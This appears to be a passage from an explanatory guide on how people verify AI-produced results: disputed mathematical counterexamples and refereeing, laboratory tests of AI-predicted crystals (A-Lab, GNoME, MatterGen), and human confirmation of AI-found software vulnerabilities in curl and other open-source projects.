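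Shuoxing Zhou had found a different counterexample at about the same time, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) constructs two such groups. Both constructions combine a commutative group D with a second group H that acts on it. A Fourier transform turns D into a space of points, and the algebra depends on how H moves those points but not on how they are added. Two different groups can therefore have the same algebra if a suitable map matches the movements without preserving addition. Zhou's map sends a point (z, y) to (z, y + R(z)), where R is quadratic. A specialist can check this part in a few pages. The rest of the paper proves that the groups have the two required properties and are different.

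Zhou thanks professors Cyril Houdayer, Yi-Jun Yao and Yehuda Shalom for their comments, and the mathematician Soham Chakraborty for a careful reading. He also writes that specialists already considered the original conjecture too broad, so a counterexample was not implausible. These constructions do not settle a narrower version of the conjecture, about groups called higher-rank lattices.

In September J. L. Nielsen argued that OpenAI's disproof was invalid and that the conjecture remained open. In his abstract, which the Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted, he describes two separate failures in OpenAI's construction and says that he has formalised both in Lean. Specialists do not seem to have published an assessment of these alleged failures. But his conclusion that the conjecture remains open is very probably wrong, because it conflicts with Zhou's counterexample, which uses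 different groups. He may still have found a flaw in OpenAI's own construction, and the one favourable report on Chapter 4 is only weak evidence that he did not.

Both sides say that Lean accepted their code, so unless Lean has a bug, at least one of them must have misunderstood what its code proves. Someone who knows the field could settle this by comparing each side's formal statements with its claims.

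### How to organise a reading

An organiser should first fix the exact version of the manuscript and write down its main claim. She can then divide the argument wherever it starts to require a different kind of expertise. The simplified Erdős proof could be divided like this:

| Part | Reader | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Turning lattice points into points in the plane | Expert in the geometry of numbers | Do enough of the moves stay inside the region? |
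| Finding the set U | Algebraic number theorist | Does the counting argument give enough different numbers? |
| Finding suitable number systems | Expert in class field towers | Do the cited theorems apply to the chosen primes? |
| Joining the parts | Someone who has read all of them | Do the constants stay fixed as f grows? |

The last reader is important because a proof can fail even when every part is right under its own assumptions. In this proof, several constants must stay the same as the number systems grow. If one of them grew too, both lemmas could still be true, but the conclusion would not follow.

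A referee has to do more than follow the text. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) checked AI-written proofs of five results about Banach spaces. They chose the subject partly because checking proofs in it requires knowledge of the area's literature. They read each proof, confirmed that the theorems it cited applied, compared the result with the original question and rewrote the argument, correcting some minor mistakes.

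Readers should record which steps they worked out themselves, which they only followed and which they accepted from the literature. Alon and colleagues, for example, took a bound on one quantity from a published source and noted that ChatGPT had helped them find it. Another reader can look up that source. "I found no errors" is much less useful than such a record, because nobody can tell how likely the reader was to find one. If the result will support an expensive decision, two people should read each part and submit their reports before they discuss it, so that neither simply adopts the other's opinion.

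Corrections to both the proof and the reviews should be public. Anyone who reports an error should quote the formula from the typeset manuscript and say which version it came from. If the objection turns out to be wrong, the organiser should leave it in the record and explain why it was withdrawn. Without that record, other readers may repeat the objection or waste time rediscovering why it fails.

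### Rules for accepting a proof

Journals and prize committees need rules for deciding when such a reading is enough. The *Annals* adopted a policy on computer-assisted proofs after the Kepler submission. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each of the Millennium Prize problems, last made major changes to its rules in 2018. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which a working group wrote after a conference of about 60 researchers, only recommends standards for those who accept or reject results.

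| Source of the rules | What a result needs | How they treat work by computers |
|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Mathematics* | Approval by editors and referees | Referees check the human part as usual and examine how the authors guarded against errors in the computer part |
| Clay Mathematics Institute | Publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians | No separate test |
| Leiden Declaration | Peer review and human authors who take full responsibility | Authors disclose AI use, and journals may require formal proofs or human explanations |

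The *Annals* policy suited Hales's proof, in which a person reduced the problem to calculations that a computer carried out. It fits AI-written proofs less well, because an AI may have written both the reduction and the code. An editor could treat the whole text as the human part and have referees read it, or treat it as computer output and examine how the authors checked it. These choices could require very different amounts of work.

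Clay's rules treat publication and acceptance separately, and past cases show why. Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture appeared in a refereed journal in 2021, but most mathematicians do not accept it. Grigori Perelman never submitted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture to a journal. Other mathematicians wrote long accounts that filled in his arguments, and Clay awarded him the prize in 2010, though he declined it. The institute can accept publication outside a journal, so an AI proof released as Lean code might eventually qualify. But the two-year wait in the rules would serve little purpose unless people used it to study the proof.

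The Leiden Declaration places the heaviest demands on authors, making them solely responsible for the correctness of their arguments, even those written by AI. A Lean proof of the theorem therefore does not excuse them from checking the prose. The declaration also says that press releases and blog posts cannot replace peer review. This rule is reasonable for the published record, but it does not help someone who must decide this month whether to use a result.

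### More proofs than readers

Some proofs take much longer to check than others. Twelve referees could not finish checking the proof of the Kepler conjecture in four years, while Litt needed little time to accept the Erdős disproof. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper may be closer to the Kepler case. Gamburd (2026) notes in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that AI agents produced the 166-page proof in 88 hours, and that soon after its release nobody had publicly claimed to have read it all. At an hour a page, one reader would need almost twice as long as the agents took.

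If a careful reading takes 40 hours on average, reading each of the 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's October release once would take 28,880 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work for one person. Two readers per paper would double that.

Money alone will not solve this. If all of the $15 million that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation promised for assessing AI mathematics were cash, it would pay for 150,000 hours at $100 an hour, about five times as many as the calculation requires. But only a few people may be able to judge a particular paper, and they have other work. Henry Yuen was an obvious person to check the theorem in Chapter 6 of "Ten Advances" because he had proved a weaker version in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he recalls that he received the write-up a couple of days before he wrote his post but was too busy to look at it. He presumed the proof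 was correct and mentioned that there was supposedly a Lean version.

Suppose a subfield has ten competent referees who can each spend 100 hours a year on AI-written proofs. At 40 hours per paper, they can read 25 papers a year. If 50 arrive each year, the backlog grows by 25 annually. Suppose also that 30 of the 50 come with a Lean proof of the main theorem, and that checking the formal statement takes four hours. Checking those 30 takes 120 hours, which leaves 880. Reading the other 20 in full takes 800 hours, and the remaining 80 are enough to study two of the formally verified arguments that other mathematicians most want to understand.

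## Testing AI predictions in the chemistry laboratory

A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its axioms, but chemistry has no equivalent way to confirm that a compound will form. The calculations behind such a prediction are approximations, and most of them describe a crystal at absolute zero, not the reaction in a furnace. To check the prediction, a chemist has to make the substance, measure it and interpret the measurement.

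Laboratory tests of AI predictions can give disappointing results. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to make 34 compounds that public databases listed as stable or close to it. Researchers fill these databases by calculating the energy of each candidate crystal. A candidate counts as stable if no mixture of other listed compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. AI has greatly increased the number of candidates by proposing crystals and estimating their energies quickly.

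Each of the 34 targets combined three elements. The team melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, held some samples at 1,000 °C for a week, and used X-rays to identify the products.

| What formed | Targets |
|---|---|
| A structure that at least one database predicted to be stable | 6 |
| Another ordered structure with the same composition | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
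| Another disordered solid | 1 |
| A mixture of other compounds | 11 |
| Something the team could not identify | 4 |

The first two rows give a success rate of 8 out of 34, or 24 per cent. But three of the eight compounds were already in the literature and two more were close to earlier reports, so only three were new by the team's strictest standard. Counting only those three lowers the rate to 9 per cent. Arc melting is quick and cheap, so either rate may be high enough to justify trying to make a predicted compound, though not to justify building a product around one that nobody has made.

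Predictions about reactions can fail just as badly. *Crucible* (2026), a set of chemistry research tasks for AI agents, includes questions about a reaction's yield, the amount of product as a percentage of the maximum possible. The language model GLM-5.3 considered whether an additive might poison the palladium catalyst in one reaction, dismissed the idea as speculative and predicted a yield of 80 per cent. The measured yield was 0.5 per cent. For reactions with yields below 20 per cent, only one of 140 predictions by various models came within 10 percentage points of the measured yield, whereas answering "10 per cent" every time would have come that close in every case.

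### Why a measurement needs interpreting

Chemists usually identify a crystalline powder by X-ray diffraction. Regularly spaced layers of atoms reflect X-rays strongly at certain angles, which produces a pattern of peaks. The angles depend on the spacing of the layers, and the heights of the peaks depend on which atoms sit where. To interpret the pattern, a chemist proposes a structure, calculates the peaks it would produce, and adjusts its details until the calculated peaks match the measured ones as closely as possible. This procedure is called Rietveld refinement. A good match does not prove that the structure is right, because different structures can produce nearly the same pattern.

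Disorder is the most common source of confusion. In an ordered crystal each element has its own positions, whereas in a disordered one two or more elements share positions at random, as sodium and potassium do in a solid solution of their chlorides. The databases contain ordered structures because the standard calculations require a definite atom in each position. But heat favours disorder, and about half of the recorded crystals have some disorder.

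Ordering usually adds peaks to the X-ray diffraction pattern, though they can be too faint to see. One of the 34 targets, Al₈FeCo₇, differs from its disordered version only in how the iron and cobalt atoms are arranged. Iron has 26 electrons and cobalt has 27, so their atoms scatter X-rays almost equally. Di Gianluca and colleagues calculated that the extra peaks would be at most 0.04 per cent as strong as the main one. They listed the result as disordered, but it may have been the ordered compound that the database predicted.

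The same problem affected Microsoft's MatterGen, an AI model that proposes crystals with chosen properties. In 2025 its developers reported making one of its proposals, TaCr₂O₆, in a disordered form. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, reanalysed their published diffraction data. He started from TaCrO₄, a disordered compound first reported in 1971 and included in MatterGen's training data, and got a better fit than the developers had. Their refinement had set the thermal motion of the atoms to exactly zero, which is physically impossible and distorted their estimate of the composition. Juelsholt estimated that 43 per cent of the metal atoms were tantalum, compared with 33 per cent in MatterGen's proposal and 50 per cent in TaCrO₄.

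Juelsholt concludes that TaCr₂O₆ is not new. His conclusion depends on treating a series of tantalum–chromium oxides as one known material, since nobody had reported the exact composition that MatterGen proposed. He also had to guess at a correction for the instrument, and he recommends measuring the sample again. He found no other public MatterGen proposals that matched known compounds, except some iron-based oxides that the developers had already flagged as probably disordered. Still, TaCr₂O₆ was MatterGen's showcase example, and it is poor evidence that the model can find new kinds of material.

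### The A-Lab and its critics

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days. Machine-learning models trained on published syntheses proposed recipes, and robots mixed and heated the powders and measured the products. Other models interpreted the diffraction patterns, and an automated Rietveld refinement confirmed the results. If less than half of a sample was the target compound, the system tried another recipe.

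Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the analysis publicly soon after publication. He then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others for a full reanalysis. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined 43 products, including two that had needed human help. They concluded that none was a new material. In 36 cases the A-Lab team had claimed that the target made up most of the sample, and the critics found at least one of four problems in 35 of these:

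| Problem | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fitted the data very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| The data showed no sign of the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound itself was already known | 3 |

Mg₃NiO₄ shows how such a mistake happens. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions, which should produce a peak near 21.1 degrees. The measured pattern had no such peak. It matched a disordered mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years. The atomic spacing also agreed with a mixture of three parts magnesium to one part nickel, the proportions in the recipe. The A-Lab had probably made a material with the right composition but without the order that would have made it new. Five other products were probably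 relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

Leeman and colleagues extracted their data from published plots and did not claim that their own fits were final. Their broader objection was that the A-Lab had looked for evidence of its target without also testing whether known compounds could explain the pattern.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's leaders, replied in December 2023 with more data, which he said confirmed the syntheses. According to Chemistry World (2024), he accepted that a person could refine the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

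In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues write that they had meant the compounds were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They changed the end of the paper's title from "novel materials" to "inorganic materials". They also removed one compound that they had mistakenly included in the training data. They reanalysed the other 40 claimed successes by hand and found four inconclusive, which leaves 36 successes from 57 targets. Reviewers checked this reanalysis.

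The two sides still use different definitions of success. The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts a partially disordered version of the target as a success, which gives a rate of 63 per cent. The critics' analysis gives zero if success requires a new, ordered compound. The higher figure is relevant to someone who wants a robot to make oxides from a list, but the lower one is more relevant to anyone looking for new materials.

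### Were GNoME's predictions new or useful?

The A-Lab had checked its targets against predictions from GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that the company announced at the same time. DeepMind reported 2.2 million new crystal structures, listed 384,870 of them as stable, and called this an "order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, proposed that a predicted material should be novel, credible and useful, and found little evidence of compounds that were all three. They picked ten entries at random from GNoME's list of stable materials and found a recorded crystal with a matching structure for every one. In most cases the known structure was more symmetrical, because GNoME had put very similar elements in separate positions. For example, it predicted an ordered arrangement of terbium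 and samarium in TbSmSeO₂, but their ions have the same charge and nearly the same size, so they would almost certainly mix.

Some entries on the list are also unlikely to be useful. Cheetham and Seshadri counted 41,667 entries, or 11 per cent of the list, that contain a radioactive element such as actinium or plutonium. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium-227, so nobody is likely to build anything from a new actinium compound.

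DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all its claims and that scientists elsewhere had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials. It also said it had deliberately included known structures with different elements. That reasonably answers part of the criticism, since a compound with a familiar structure can still be new, and replacing one element can greatly change a material's properties. But the hundreds of successes do not give a success rate, because nobody knows how many attempts failed. Other laboratories also choose compounds for their own reasons, and may choose the ones that are easiest to make.

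### Setting up a fair test

The first step is to find out whether the predicted compounds are new. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the main record of crystals that people have made, had 245,944 entries in its first 2026 version, according to *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials* (2026). A search by formula can miss a known disordered compound whose formula differs slightly from that of the ordered prediction, so searching by structure helps. Widdowson and Kurlin (2024), in *Navigation maps of the material space for automated self-driving labs*, define novelty as the distance between a crystal and its nearest neighbour among the known ones. *Substitution-Based Analysis* instead tests whether a chemist could have reached the crystal by swapping elements in a known one, and sorts AI-generated crystals into duplicates, substituted structures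 and those that match nothing.

Database labels are unreliable too. The Materials Project, a large public database, marked the compound YSnCu as "theoretical" although its structure was on record. Di Gianluca and colleagues found this only through a later, more thorough literature search. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, had a language model search the web for earlier syntheses before they chose their targets. Even so, similar structures were already on record for most of the compounds they made. Nd₃BTeO₉, a GNoME prediction that they made almost pure, had no structure in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, but an earlier paper had described its synthesis.

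The tester should then choose targets at random from the remaining list. If the developers choose, they will pick the compounds they expect to work, and the success rate will apply only to those. If the tester cannot work with some compounds, for example because they are toxic, the tester should exclude them before drawing the sample and limit the conclusion to the kinds of compounds that remain.

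She should also write down what will count as success, including how pure the sample must be and whether a disordered version qualifies. Prein and colleagues report 7 successes out of 16. They had heated 24 samples, but eight stuck to their crucibles and could not be analysed. The success rate was therefore 44 per cent of the samples measured and 29 per cent of those attempted. One sample counted as a success although the target made up only 3.3 per cent of it, far below the A-Lab's 50 per cent threshold for success.

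The number of recipes tried for each target also matters, because a failed synthesis may only mean that the recipe was wrong. The corrected A-Lab paper reports that 30 per cent of the 353 recipes produced their targets, although 63 per cent of the targets eventually formed. A tester who tries only one recipe per compound will reject many compounds that another chemist could make.

### How many predictions to test

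Suppose a chemist tests 30 predictions chosen at random from an AI's list, and all 30 succeed. The list could still contain many failures. If its failure rate is f, the chance of drawing 30 successes is (1 − f)³⁰. That chance is 21 per cent if f is 5 per cent, and 4 per cent if f is 10 per cent.

If 30 predictions are tested and all 30 succeed, the true failure rate, f, could still be as high as about 10 per cent. By convention, a failure rate is ruled out at 95 per cent confidence if it would produce a result this good less than 5 per cent of the time. The chance of 30 successes in a row is (1 − f)³⁰, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives f = 9.5 per cent. When every test succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives roughly the same limit.

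| Random tests, all successful | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The ten GNoME entries that Cheetham and Seshadri picked at random all matched known structures, which is good evidence that most of the list does too. By the same arithmetic, though, up to 26 per cent of the list, or about 100,000 crystals, might not match any.

The calculation works only for random samples. Di Gianluca and colleagues chose their 34 targets from three lists, each based on a rough idea of what might help a compound form, and used only elements they had in stock. If they had drawn the targets at random, 8 successes would imply a success rate between roughly 12 and 40 per cent for the databases as a whole. Their result shows that many listed compounds fail to form by this method, but we cannot use it to estimate the databases' overall success rate.

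### Why one chemical family says little about another

Two earlier tests that Di Gianluca and colleagues describe had almost opposite results. Gautier and colleagues tried to make 16 predicted compounds from one family, in which three elements combine in equal numbers and have 18 outer electrons between them, and 15 formed. Narayan and colleagues tried to make 15 sulfides and selenides from combinations of elements with no known three-element compound, and none formed. At 95 per cent confidence, the first result implies a success rate of at least 74 per cent and the second a rate of at most 18 per cent. The combined rate of 15 out of 31 would misrepresent both groups.

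A large sample from one family of predictions does not show how accurate the whole list is. In a hypothetical list of 10,000 predictions, 1,000 belong to a well-understood family in which 90 per cent are right, and only 5 per cent of the other 9,000 are right. A chemist who tests only the well-understood family will find a success rate of about 90 per cent, even with a large sample, but the rate for the whole list is 13.5 per cent. A random sample of the whole list would estimate the overall rate correctly, but only about three of every 30 tests would come from the better family, too few to estimate that family's rate. Someone who needs a rate for each family has to sample each one separately.

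The difference between molecules and inorganic solids can matter just as much. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that the A-Lab's approach seemed better suited to molecular compounds. Changing a molecule's composition visibly changes how it packs into a crystal, but in an inorganic solid one element can replace another at random without changing the structure.

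Di Gianluca and colleagues also looked for what their successes had in common. Eleven of their targets had a low predicted chance of disorder, lay below the energy threshold in one database, and were calculated to be stable under small vibrations. Eight of the 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. This filter is promising, but the team measured its success on the same compounds they had used to find it. The result is also sensitive to the cut-off for disorder, a probability of 0.2, because the value for ZrPt₅Si, one of the three new compounds, rounds to 0.20. The filter needs to be tested on new targets before anyone relies on a success rate of 8 in 11.

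### A second laboratory and a second technique

A second laboratory can catch contaminated ingredients, faulty equipment and steps that the first team forgot to write down. *Organic Syntheses*, a journal of methods for making organic compounds, has required this kind of replication since 1921. Before publication, chemists in one editor's laboratory follow the authors' detailed instructions. If they cannot get a similar yield and purity, the editors ask the authors for help, and reject the procedure if the problem remains. The editors have reported that roughly one submission in ten fails. The failure rate in ordinary journals is probably higher, because authors who submit to *Organic Syntheses* know that someone will repeat their work.

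Researchers seldom check AI-proposed compounds by making them again. Leeman and colleagues reanalysed published measurements without remaking the compounds, as did Juelsholt. Their work could reveal errors in how the measurements were interpreted, but not in the experiment itself.

Repeating the synthesis will not correct a mistaken interpretation if both laboratories use the same measurement. Two teams could each make Al₈FeCo₇, obtain identical X-ray patterns and still not know whether the iron and cobalt are ordered. Neutron diffraction could help, because iron and cobalt scatter neutrons quite differently. Leeman and colleagues point out that several chemical societies require evidence of a new material's composition as well as its structure. A spectrometer can measure how much of each element is present, but it may give only an average if the sample is a mixture. Chemists should choose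 a second technique that would give a different result if the most likely alternative explanation were true.

### Blind prediction contests

Scientists can also test predictions against measurements that nobody has published yet. In the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which has run every two years since 1994, experimenters provide proteins whose structures they have recently found or expect to find soon. Contestants receive only each protein's sequence of amino acids, the units that make up its chain, and submit predicted structures by a deadline. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structures. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 on the main measure, where a score of about 90 means that a predicted structure is roughly as accurate as an experimental one.

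The design prevents several of the problems with A-Lab and MatterGen. Contestants cannot pick their favourite targets or adjust the scoring afterwards, and the answers cannot be in the training data if they are truly unpublished.

The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre has run similar tests for crystals of organic molecules since 1999. Contestants receive a diagram of a molecule and predict how copies of it will pack together. The seventh test, whose results were published in 2024, had seven targets. Many groups reproduced the known crystals of a small agricultural chemical, but few succeeded with the more complex targets. Two groups correctly predicted disorder for the first time in these contests. Some methods also produced largely the same sets of candidate structures, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

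Both contests use substances that already exist, because the organisers need a measured structure to score predictions against. A high score therefore shows that a method can find the structure of a real substance, but not how often it predicts substances that nobody can make. Finding that out requires trying to synthesise the predicted substances, as in the test of 34 compounds.

### What a model's confidence score adds

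AlphaFold gives each amino acid in a predicted protein a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score estimates how well the distances between nearby atoms would agree with an experimental structure. A score above 90 means very high confidence, while a score below 50 often marks a floppy region with no fixed shape. DeepMind trained the system to produce these scores using proteins with known structures, so researchers can compare the scores with the errors. When DeepMind released predictions for nearly all human proteins in 2021, 36 per cent of the amino acids scored above 90 and 58 per cent scored above 70.

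These scores separate the reliable parts of a prediction from the doubtful ones, so a biologist can use a well-scored section to plan an experiment and ignore a poorly scored loop. But pLDDT mainly describes local structure. Two halves of a protein can both score above 90 even if AlphaFold has put them at the wrong angle to each other. AlphaFold estimates that kind of mistake separately, with a measure called predicted aligned error. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental maps of proteins. Many agreed closely, but even some very high-confidence predictions were wrong about the orientation of large sections or the details of small ones. A specialist can use the scores to find the parts that need checking, but the scores come from the same model as the prediction, so they are not an independent check.

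Scores from other systems may mean something different. Prein and colleagues selected only candidates that scored above 0.95 for how likely a chemist was to be able to make them, yet 7 of the 16 they analysed matched the target. Their score is an average ranking, so 0.95 means roughly that a candidate ranked above 95 per cent of the pool, not that it had a 95 per cent chance of forming.

Even when a model's score represents a probability, chemists need a record of outcomes to judge how far to trust it. The same is true of the confidence that a language model states in words. SyntheFormer, a model that predicts which crystals chemists can make, gave Y₆FeSi₂S₁₄ a probability of 0.961 and BaYb₂F₈ a probability of 0.753. *Synthesizability Prediction of Crystalline Structures with Structure-Aware Feature Learning and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that other groups made both compounds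 in 2025. These are successes, but the developers chose the compounds from new literature after they had been made, and chemists seldom publish failed attempts. To find out what a score of 0.75 means, someone would have to try to make a random sample of the compounds with scores near 0.75 and count how many form.

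## Confirming what an AI says about the security of software

A programmer can often test a claim about software much faster than a chemist can test a predicted compound, because she can run the software. How conclusive that test is depends on what the AI claimed.

An AI's claim that a program has a flaw can come with evidence an expert can check, such as an input that makes the program crash or reveal data it should protect. The expert can run the input on an isolated copy of the program and watch what happens.

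A claim that a repair works is harder to confirm, because it covers every input that could trigger the flaw and everything else the program must still do. A claim that a whole system is safe also covers kinds of attack that nobody has thought of yet, so no number of failed attacks can prove it.

### How to triage a report

The people who look after a program's code, its maintainers, have to sort real flaws from false reports. They can take each report through these steps:

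1. Ask for a demonstration that anyone can repeat, with the exact version and settings.
2. Run it on an isolated machine that has no network access, passwords or real data. Build the program from the official source code, since the reporter's copy may differ.
3. Find out whether the fault is in the program or in the demonstration. A script that misuses a library can cause its own crash.
4. Trace a path from something an attacker controls, such as a downloaded file, to the faulty code. If no such path exists in real use, the fault is a bug but not a vulnerability.
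5. Check whether someone has already reported or fixed it.
6. Judge its severity from what an attacker would gain and how common the necessary settings are, and ignore the reporter's rating.

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program with an estimated 30 billion installations. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts on his blog, he writes that AI tools now often produce good demonstrations of bugs but are much worse at telling which bugs are vulnerabilities. Many recent reports depend on combinations of options that no real application is likely to use.

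### False reports and real flaws in curl

The curl project used to pay rewards, called bug bounties, for reports of vulnerabilities. Before 2025, more than 15 per cent of the reports were correct. In 2025 the share fell below 5 per cent as people submitted AI-written reports of nonexistent flaws. Maintainers went from reading about seven reports or fewer for each real vulnerability to reading more than 20.

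According to LWN, Stenberg asked reporters whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. He ended the bounty in January 2026.

Stenberg was also accepting good AI-assisted work. Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes a news article saying that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes. AISLE, a company that sells an AI security tool, counts five vulnerabilities and 24 code changes that curl accepted from it. Whether a report came from AI was therefore a poor guide to its quality.

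The false reports then largely stopped. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) states that by April 2026 the project was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, and that 15 to 16 per cent of them described real vulnerabilities. The end of the rewards may have helped, but the models had also improved.

Even strong models still produce exaggerated reports. In May, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) described a report produced with Anthropic's Claude Mythos that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which curl's maintainers accepted one. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* covers a week-long review by a Trail of Bits engineer, in cooperation with OpenAI. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code, sent curl a much larger batch of findings.

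| Search | Claimed vulnerabilities or issues | Vulnerabilities curl accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, May | 5 | 1 |
| Trail of Bits with OpenAI, June | 22 | 1 by 12 June |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 |

Of the 45 findings in the November batch, the maintainers classed five as vulnerabilities, 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The remaining finding was completely wrong, and its proposed repair would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix. So 41 findings (91 per cent) identified a real problem, but only 11 per cent identified a vulnerability. Part of that gap arose because the project had recently raised its threshold for the lowest severity level.

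Since 26 October, the curl project has handled security reports of low and medium severity in public. Each report starts out labelled for assessment, and outsiders can challenge the maintainers' verdict. This gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a minor flaw but lets more people share the work.

### How many AI findings people have confirmed

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on human checks of AI findings. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms reproduce each candidate they review, decide whether it is real and rate its severity. By that date, they had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 per cent.

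Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a confirmed finding as a real one, including duplicates and problems that the maintainers will not fix. The 94 per cent is therefore most fairly compared with the 91 per cent of curl's November batch that were real problems. A maintainer who expected 94 per cent of Anthropic's reports to need an urgent repair would be badly miscalibrated.

The rate also may not apply to the 31,590 candidates that nobody outside the company had reviewed, because Anthropic sends the most serious ones for review first instead of drawing a random sample. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, but Anthropic had sent 3,225 of them directly, without this review, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

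Severity ratings are less reliable than the confirmation rate suggests. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the ratings of findings that both Claude and the maintainers assessed. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them as high or critical, compared with 51.3 per cent for the maintainers. Garrity's employer sells vulnerability data, but anyone can repeat the comparison using Anthropic's public ledger.

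In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complains that Anthropic withholds details and that outsiders have to take its figures on trust. Publishing unrepaired flaws would help attackers, so Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding and reveals the details later. Readers can then confirm that nobody changed the description, but they still have to test the flaw. By November maintainers had patched 629 of the reported vulnerabilities. Anthropic considers patches a more reliable measure than confirmations, though a slow one.

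OpenAI has also given large totals. In March, The Hacker News (2026) reported that the company's Codex Security tool had scanned more than 1.2 million code changes in 30 days and produced 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. These totals do not include how many findings people checked, so readers cannot calculate a confirmation rate from them.

### Testing repairs

To test a repair, a maintainer first runs the original demonstration on the repaired program. The demonstration should now fail, but it would also fail if the repair blocked only that one input or disabled the whole feature. The project's ordinary tests should reveal a disabled feature. To catch a repair that is too narrow, the maintainer needs variations on the original input, and a technique called fuzzing can generate thousands of them automatically.

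She should then read the change to check that it removes the cause and adds no new faults. Stenberg reports that as soon as curl announces a fix, researchers use AI to look for omissions in it and for similar mistakes elsewhere. A project can run the same search before it releases the fix.

The AI Cyber Challenge measured both finding and repairing flaws. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the contest from 2023 to 2025, and teams entered systems that worked without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real C and Java projects. According to *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, the final in August 2025 was the largest test of such systems up to then. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the results:

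| Planted flaws in the final | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 70 | 100% |
| Found | 54 | 77% |
| Repaired | 43 | 61% |

DARPA announced that the teams found 86 per cent of the planted flaws and repaired 68 per cent. These percentages fit the same counts if the total is 63, so the two versions probably differ only in how many planted flaws they include. The teams repaired 80 per cent of the flaws they found.

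The teams also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and DARPA confirms that they patched 11 of them. All 11 were in Java projects. The teams produced three of those patches without demonstrating the flaw, which makes the patches harder to check because there is no input to run before and after applying them. The average cost per completed task was about $152. Finalists who went on to search other important software had found 83 more vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

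Together, the teams missed 16 of the 70 planted flaws. A search with a 77 per cent chance of finding each flaw independently would find all ten flaws in a program only about 7 per cent of the time. Today's models are much stronger, but a report of no flaws from one still means little unless the reader knows how often the model misses them.

### What a formally verified program guarantees

Someone who wants assurance about every input needs a proof. The best-known example is the proof for seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do). In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced that they had used the proof assistant Isabelle to verify seL4's 8,700 lines of C code.

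They first wrote a specification, a formal description of what each operation should do. They then proved that the C code can do only what the specification allows, so any rule that holds for every behaviour in the specification also holds for the code. The proof also rules out common faults, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Testing and early use had revealed 16 defects in the code, and the verification uncovered another 144. Later proofs showed that the kernel can stop one program from changing or reading another's data.

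These guarantees depend on several assumptions:

| Assumption | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The processor works as the proof's model describes | A faulty chip could ignore a memory restriction |
| Unverified start-up and low-level code is correct | The kernel could start in an unsafe state |
| Devices cannot write wherever they like in memory | A network card could overwrite the kernel |
| The specification matches what users need | The kernel could correctly enforce a bad rule |

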